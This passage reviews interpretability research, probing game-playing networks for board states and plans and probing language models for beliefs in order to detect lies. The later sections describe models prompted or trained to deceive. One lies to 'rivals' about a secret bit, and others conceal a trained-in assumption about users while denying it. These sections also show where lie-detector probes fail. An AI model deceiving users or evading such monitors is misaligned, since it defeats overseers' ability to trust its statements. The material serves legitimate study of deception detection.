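The table shows how often two networks failed in 1,000 games. One was trained on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games. Each game began with ten moves from the network's own training data, except in the last column, where it began with 60 random moves.

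| How White chose moves | Random games | Human games | Human games, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| Largest probe error | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Network's least likely move | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Network's most likely move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

The network trained on human games looked fairly sound until it started from unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it normally steers games back towards the kind it was trained on.

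A failure rate of 97.2% against an adversary is compatible with a network that is rarely wrong. On ordinary games, the random-game network chose an illegal move only 0.14% of the time, or about once in 700 positions. A chess position typically has around 30 legal moves, so an adversary that tries them all examines 700 positions in about 24 turns. More than half of this network's failures against the strongest adversary were false predictions that the game was over, not illegal moves. Other networks often failed only after move 150, the maximum length in training, so those failures may have more to do with game length than with the board.

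The probe predicted these failures poorly. Choosing moves to mislead the probe made it less accurate, but caused these failures less effectively than choosing moves at random. When the random-game network made an illegal move against this adversary, the move was legal on the probe's board only 14.4% of the time. If the network had based its moves on that board, the figure should have been close to 100%.

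Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks to predict both the next move and the board. For the version trained on 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rounded to 100%, but the network's moves were no more reliable. The strongest adversary still succeeded in 97.6% of games.

The study that used adversarial games concludes that the probed boards have no causal role in most of its networks. This goes too far, because its probes read only the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then. Karvonen's edits to earlier layers of a chess network changed its moves as the rules required. A better test would probe every layer during the same adversarial games and check whether each illegal move would have been legal on a board read from an earlier layer.

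### Complete and partial use

Whether these results contradict the probing studies depends on how much of the output the board is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if it determines the entire output. In the notation used earlier, this means that there is a function φ₂ with

f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))

for every activation z, where g reads the board and f₂ is the rest of the network. Two sequences that lead to the same board would then always produce the same predictions. A failed compression test counts against complete use, but it leaves open whether the board affects some of the predictions, which is what successful edits show.

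Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with cruder ones. This view fits both the edits and the adversarial failures, but it predicts little unless researchers can say in advance which mechanism a position will trigger.

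Passing a behavioural test does not show that a network contains a board. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A table listing the legal moves after every possible sequence would also score perfectly on the compression and distinction tests.

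## Probing game-playing networks for plans

Unlike Othello-GPT, networks that play chess, Go or Sokoban usually receive the board itself, so a probe that recovers the board shows only that the network has kept its input. Researchers therefore probe these networks for things that take work to derive from the board, such as whether a king is safe or which moves will come later. Researchers cannot derive labels for a network's plans from the rules of the game, so they need another source.

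### Concepts that a program can compute

Labels can come from another chess program. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) studied the network inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues took concepts such as king safety and material from the scoring function of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and added many of their own, such as whether a player could be checkmated on the next move. Each concept is a function of the board, so a program can label any position.

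McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training. This provides two baselines, the raw input and the untrained network, as they explain in the journal version (2022). Many concepts were hard to predict from either baseline but became predictable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probe accuracy usually levelled off by the tenth of the network's 20 blocks. Stockfish's score for threats eventually became harder to predict as AlphaZero grew stronger, so AlphaZero's concepts may differ from Stockfish's.

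There was also weak evidence of look-ahead. In the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated White's score compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The network may encode the result of the exchange, but these few positions were chosen for their large errors. McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

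Some concepts are too vague to define in a program. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took labels for probing two Go networks from comments that human reviewers wrote on about 10,000 games. Probes for patterns defined by rules had average AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, while probes for the words in the comments reached only 0.68 and 0.70. Much of the gap probably comes from the labels, because reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and leave out things obvious to both players.

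### What counts as the right answer for a plan

Researchers can label a network's plan by letting the network play on and recording what it does, or by using a solver to find the best line of play. Either label can be wrong. The recorded behaviour differs from the original plan if the network replans partway through, and the solver's line differs from it if the network plans badly.

A probe can accurately predict a network's future moves even if the network has no plan. For example, a Sokoban player that always pushed the nearest box towards the nearest target would have no plan, but anyone who knew this rule could predict its moves from the board. Its activations might contain all the information a probe needs to make the same predictions. A powerful probe could also solve the position itself. To establish that a network has an internal plan, researchers have to show that it represents future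 actions and that this representation helps determine its present action.

### Sokoban: reading a route

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move, in steps called ticks. Earlier research had found that DRCs solve more levels when they get extra time before the first move, which suggested that they plan.

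Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Suppose the agent will push a box right twice and then up onto a target. For the second label, the box's current square and the next one get "right", the corner gets "up", and the target gets "never", as does every other square that no box will leave. Both labels come from the agent's play over the rest of the episode.

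The probes were linear and read only the 32 numbers at the square in question. With five possible answers, each probe had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. Since the answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five answers so that the most common one doesn't dominate. The probes scored far higher than ones trained on the raw observation. Reading a 3 × 3 patch instead of one square helped very little, so the network seems to store each step of a route at the square where the step will happen.

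The probe is unlikely to be solving the level itself, because a weighted sum of 32 numbers cannot search for a route through a maze of walls. Habit is harder to rule out, because the raw-observation baseline is easy to beat. A linear probe that receives only a few squares cannot take account of a wall on the other side of the board. A stricter baseline would use features of the whole board, such as the direction of the nearest target that a box can reach.

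In the examples Bush and colleagues then examined, the decoded routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, the probes' macro F1 rose over the 15 extra ticks, meaning their predictions came closer to what the agent eventually did. This is the expected result if the network was still working on a route.

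They also compared 50 snapshots from early training and found that those with more readable routes gained more from the extra time. This is consistent with planning, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of an edit.

### Sokoban: changing the route

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each edit added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

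| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked surprisingly well, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. Part of the effect may therefore come from making the short route look abnormal. Repeating "never" on those squares at every step could also act like a wall, which even an agent without a plan would walk around. However, the routes the probes decoded after the edits also changed to the long way round.

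Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, considered such handmade levels too easy and tested edits on hard levels from a standard collection. They trained another DRC of the same design and probed all three layers together. Their edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to a value α:

h′ = h + p max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

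where h is the activation and p is the probe's vector. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if any of three alternatives worked.

| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Any of three worked |
|---|---|---|---|
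| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Two of the probes had F1 scores above 70% but almost no effect on the agent when used for edits. Only the box probe had a strong effect. It could also predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

Taufeeque and colleagues added the last column because the network seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box. However, three attempts would succeed more often than one even if the network did not avoid traps. Three independent attempts at the average rates would give 87%, 20%, 16% and 13%, close to the figures in the table. The higher figures in the last column are therefore not separate evidence that the network avoids traps.

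Edits to the agent's path worked in over 90% of cases in Bush and colleagues' study and 7% in the later one, largely because the levels differed. When the agent is pushing a box, the box's route already determines where the agent goes. In Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes first, so its own path mattered. Bush and colleagues also edited several squares of the route, whereas the later edits changed only the current square and left the rest of the old plan in place.

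The network often returned to a better plan when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing. Both a planner and an agent that reacts afresh to each position should do this, so the result does not help distinguish between them.

The agent's tendency to walk in circles is more informative. Every step carries a penalty, yet the agent sometimes returns to where it started without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level. The box probe's F1 was 51% when the agent began a circle and 68% at matched moments when it did not. F1 then rose faster than usual, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent apparently stalls when its route is unfinished, which an agent acting on simple habit would have no reason to do.

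Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found good evidence for a plan but could not find a value attached to each alternative plan.

### A plan that needs no probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the same network's plan directly from its hidden state, without a probe, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for each square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of a route. In a "box right" channel, for instance, the number is high on squares where the agent will push a box to the right.

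To test whether the network depends on the 59 channels that hold its route, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the latest observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of these channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 channels that hold no route lowered it by 10.5%. This is the strongest evidence that the network isn't acting from habit, because an agent that reacts afresh to each position should solve almost as many levels without its stored route.

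Direct edits to the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits using the box probe. For the agent's own path, the rates were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. The probe missed much of the information that the network uses.

After identifying the channels, the researchers could also see in the weights how routes grow. The DRC applies the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels take a high value for "box right" on one square and pass it to the next square on the right. Others extend a route backwards from a target, and weaker ones extend routes around corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels spread back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets another route take over. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses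 the other.

Some channels also represent plans for different times separately. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can represent the second push before the first has happened. An agent that reacts only to the current position would not need to represent the second push so early.

The account also led to a successful prediction. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and long routes faded before they were complete. Multiplying the route-extending kernels by 1.4 kept longer routes stable and let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. This result comes from one level, but the same kinds of channels and kernels appeared in four other separately trained networks.

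### Chess: choosing the puzzles

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives a position and gives each legal move a probability. It is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate activation for each of the 64 squares.

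The labels came from chess puzzles on the website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded sequence of best moves for both players. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the rook's move is the third.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles and removes those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since a simple rule of thumb might be enough for them. It also removes the puzzles that Leela itself gets wrong, because there is no reason to expect the network to represent the correct line when it plays a different move. About 22,500 puzzles remain.

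Selecting positions that seem to need look-ahead makes the labels meaningful, but it means the results do not indicate how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed.

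### Chess: look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching. They made small changes to the board in each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that greatly altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time.

The changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. In the middle layers, the most important square was often the one where the third move would land (h4 in the example). Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive square other than these three in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

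They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting just the entry between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting all the others to zero had much less effect.

For the reading test, Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares:

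P(third move lands on y) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁ + c)

Here h₁ is the activation on the square where the first move lands, h_y is the activation on a candidate square, and U, V and c are learned. The probe identified the landing square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 15% on a network with random weights, whose activations are a scrambled copy of the board, so the probe cannot be solving the puzzles itself from such a copy. The weaker version of Leela would be a more demanding baseline, because it has learned a good deal about chess but fails these puzzles.

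*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on a random network. The results also depended heavily on the pattern of squares. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first square and the third move landed elsewhere, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

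Cruz also looked for alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that later moves in both lines affect the choice. The earlier study followed only one line per puzzle.

### Look-ahead or a familiar pattern

The chess evidence is easier to explain as pattern matching than the Sokoban evidence is. Leela's training targets came from the search of an earlier version, so training rewarded predicting the results of search by any method. Suppose the network has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. Because the pattern includes h4, damaging the activation on that square would make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice, and a probe could learn that the rook goes there,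 even though the network had not worked through the moves in order. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

One of Jenner and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain this way. Many of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece. A "rook head", for example, connects squares a rook's move apart. The researchers blocked information from the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would make that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not what the piece would do from its new square. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use the consequences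 of a future move, at least in these puzzles.

### Finding a move and not playing it

Leela can also compute the right line and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output step to the activations after each layer, with the contributions of later layers switched off, to find which move the network would have chosen at that point. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They called these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using Jenner and colleagues' criteria except that Leela's final answer had to be wrong. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the game reached that move.

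The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. The two ways of labelling a plan disagree on the forgotten puzzles because Leela does not play the first move of the solver's line. The probe usually identifies the third move of that line correctly, but its output is wrong as a forecast of what Leela will do next.

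The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela preferred a quiet move, one without a check or capture, in 68%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety. They used positions from ordinary play to compute a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way after layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

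The edit shows that caution influences Leela's final choice, but it may do more than recover solutions that Leela had already found. In a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not it looked ahead. The edited network failed 129 puzzles in the general set that Leela had solved before the edit.

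Leela had probably never trained on positions like the forgotten puzzles, and its preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games, carried over to them. Its training objective does not explain the mistakes. On these puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average.

### A network that plays at a chosen strength

Maia-2 is a chess network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. The rating is an input, so researchers can vary it while keeping the network and the position the same. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this in *Playing Dumb* to investigate whether the network loses information about the position when it imitates a weak player, or keeps it and uses it differently. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating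 and finds the best move at higher ones.

Linear probes for 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating levels, and probes trained at one level worked at the others. These results are not very surprising on their own, because each concept is a function of the board, which is the same at every rating. A network that simply preserved its input might produce the same results.

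The researchers therefore tested whether the activations at low ratings could support better moves. They retrained only the network's last layer, which turns activations into moves, using a separate copy for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

The retrained layer is in effect a linear probe for the best move. In all its training positions, the weak player's favourite move is a blunder, so the layer might only have learned to avoid that move. To check this, Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating and then applied it to the lower ones. It still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. The information needed for strong moves must therefore have a similar form at both ends of the rating scale.

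The improvement was also narrow. In all but the lowest rating band, a layer trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts.

Strengthening sparse autoencoder features that matched the relevant concept raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. This intervention changes the network's own computation instead of replacing its output layer, and it left probe accuracy almost unchanged. The experiments support the view that Maia-2 keeps information about threats and similar concepts when imitating a weak player, but that this information has less influence on the move.

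All 172 concepts describe the current board, so the study does not show whether Maia-2 also represents a line of future moves when it plays badly. Jenner and colleagues' patching method could test this. If patching the square of a strong third move affects the network's output at a high rating but not at a low one, the network does not look ahead at the low rating. If it affects the output at both ratings, a later stage produces the weak move, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

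## Probing language models for beliefs

In Othello, a researcher can check a probe against the board and an edit against the rules. Neither check is available for beliefs in language models. People may know that "The Earth travels around the Sun" is true, but no program can compute whether a model believes it. If an edit made a model treat this sentence as false, the model should presumably answer "no" when asked whether it is true, but no rule determines what the model should then say about seasons, eclipses or the length of a year.

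Much of this research aims to detect lies, which most researchers define as statements that the speaker believes to be false. They therefore have to decide when a model believes something. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence:

1. The context clearly establishes the fact, for example because a tool has just reported it to the model.
2. The model states the fact reliably when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and contradicts it only under pressure.
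3. The model has learned to predict a body of text that it could not predict well without the fact.

None of these criteria relies on activations, so researchers can check a probe against them. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test lie detectors only on lies that some other method can expose.

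### Truth directions and their critics

Researchers designed early probes to detect truth rather than lies. In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched without labels for directions that separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements in 2023 and reported a linear direction for truth that carried over from one set of statements to another.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that probes trained on true and false statements detect truth. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes and found that the probes misclassified negations of statements in their training data, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A truth probe should give the opposite answer when a sentence is negated. Bürger and colleagues later found that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether the sentence is negated,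 and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

A probe might also pick up the wording of statements. Garg applied the floor method to published probes of language models, using only counts of short runs of letters and words (n-grams) as the simple features. The floor was near chance for most single sets of statements. But it reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, because the wording of the numbers predicts the label. We therefore learn little about the model when a probe succeeds on these sets.

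Transfer between topics is a better test, because wording learned on one topic rarely helps on the next. When Garg trained the floor classifier on the two number sets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49, no better than chance. The published probes reached 0.97, so

U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

Probes trained on statements about cities gave a similar result when tested on negated translations, with accuracies of 0.96 to 0.99 against a floor of 0.50. Nobody can compute the ceiling here, so Garg sets it to 1, which could make U too low but not too high.

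Probes can predict more from wording alone when the inputs are place names or conversations. Letter combinations in the names of places around the world account for 61% of the variation in their coordinates, but published probes on Llama-2 still recovered between 63% and 77% of the headroom above that floor. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest. Probes could reach scores like these by using borough names and street numbers, even if the model had no map of the city.

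Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status had reported accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. An n-gram classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, which a language model had written to reveal these attributes. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained it on conversations written by one model and tested it on those written by another. Testing the probes in the same way would leave them more room to outperform the classifier.

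### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Even if a probe predicts its labels clearly better than the wording does, those labels may fit more than one description. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation, gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

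| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model replies with a single letter. Each trial uses new letters for the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't identify the value just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce. The probes are linear and read the residual stream at the last position before the reply.

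Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model complies and answers honestly. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on these trials, so a probe for one gets the same training data as a probe for the other and ends up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show which of the two it reads.

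On rival trials the two labels are opposites. AUROC for truth is the probability that a random trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random trial with bit 0. For the prescribed answer, the two groups change places:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(bit-0 trial scores higher than bit-1 trial) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

with ties counting as one half. Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two always sum to one, whatever the model is like. A truth score far below chance is thus also a high score for the prescribed answer, and does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

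Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials (mixed training), and tested both on new rival trials. Some of the models had learned the game through rewards, and others were only told to deceive rivals. The table gives the AUROC for truth at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
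| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the last two rows, the model gave every rival the same value, and that value was false about half the time. The ally-trained probes did not invert in those rows, so identical labels do not guarantee a low score.

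Mixed training works because truth and the prescribed answer disagree on half the examples. It also gives the probe about twice as many examples, including rival trials with the correct labels. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the experiment shows that the bit remains readable but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. A monitor for a model that nobody has caught lying could not be trained this way, because there would be no labelled lies to train on.

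### The parallel with black and white

Othello researchers faced the same ambiguity when they chose between colour and mine or yours. The formula for a disc's colour, c = m × t, has a counterpart here. If +1 and −1 stand for the two values of the bit and the answer, and r is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, then

truth = prescribed answer × r

Training a probe on ally trials is like training an Othello probe only on positions where Black is to move, since "black" and "mine" are the same label in those positions. If the network stores ownership rather than colour, the probe will swap the two colours when White is to move.

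On data from both situations, linear probes could barely read colour from Othello-GPT, but they read the truth perfectly in the secret-bit game. A weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role cannot give the truth, for the same reason that applies to colour, so the activations must contain more than those two features.

The probe may simply be reading a copy of the prompt, which states the bit. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to work out the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule, for example that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence against direct copying. However, no model in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that an inferred truth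 remains readable when a model lies consistently.

Another experiment gives a reason not to train a new probe for every condition. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions and trained a new ally-only probe for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe, trained under another instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Under one wording, the new probe and the fixed probe both classified every ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Researchers could easily mistake the differences between the new probes for changes in the model. Fixed probes can also mislead. Some trained on stated bits fell as low as 0.282 on inferred ones.

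### Role-play

Outside such a game, obedience and truth are harder to separate. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected two answers to each question, one in character and one from the default assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers.

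Whether a model lies when it plays a flat-earther depends on whether its answers are compared with the character's beliefs or the default assistant's. The researchers chose the assistant's because a false answer can harm users even if it fits the character. They made this choice for safety reasons, so it is not evidence of what the model believes during role-play.

In the first test, every false answer came with a character's system prompt and every true one with the default prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test put both answers after the same character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

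- likelihood: examples of wrong answers make the model expect another wrong answer;
- persona belief: the model plays someone who privately holds the false belief;
- compliance: only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

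| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
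| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of these probes fell below chance once the prompts matched. The statement-trained probe did well when truth was unlikely, so likelihood probably doesn't explain the successful transfer between topics that Garg examined. But it ranked answers in nearly reverse order when following the instruction meant giving the false answer.

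The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the model is told in the system prompt to give the wrong answer, which serves the same purpose as Jayabahu's rival trials. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising because the training separates truth from both. Its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence because the training data contain no role-played characters. The list of confounders is still incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 on role-play with matching prompts.

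These tests also cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the assistant's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so its beliefs match the truth on every question and both probes would get the same score. Separating them would require questions that the model consistently gets wrong, where a probe for beliefs should agree with the model's wrong answer.

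Natarajan and colleagues looked more closely at probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions. Each factual sentence appears once after an honest instruction and once after a dishonest one, and the probe classifies which instruction the model received. Its input leaves out the last five tokens, which usually determine whether the sentence is true. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

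The standard pair of instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. On one, where prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it knows, the pair scored only 0.374. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697, but the researchers picked them by their score on the same dataset. Jayabahu cites the 0.374 as a result that people might take for hidden knowledge, but does not claim that aliasing caused it.

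### Lies that come from training

A model that learned to conceal something during training would be a more worrying kind of liar. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular flaw. As with compiled networks, the makers know what they intended to build. But compilation guarantees that the network contains the intended variable, whereas training might produce only a habit of giving false answers. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said.

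The researchers trained 13 models, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it writes "contente", the feminine form. To check for beliefs, the researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden fact. They also asked new questions where the fact mattered indirectly. The models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one.

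The table compares three detectors on prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
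| Answer probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold for calling something a lie. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but a threshold set on ordinary text put nearly all of them on the same side. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning reveals.

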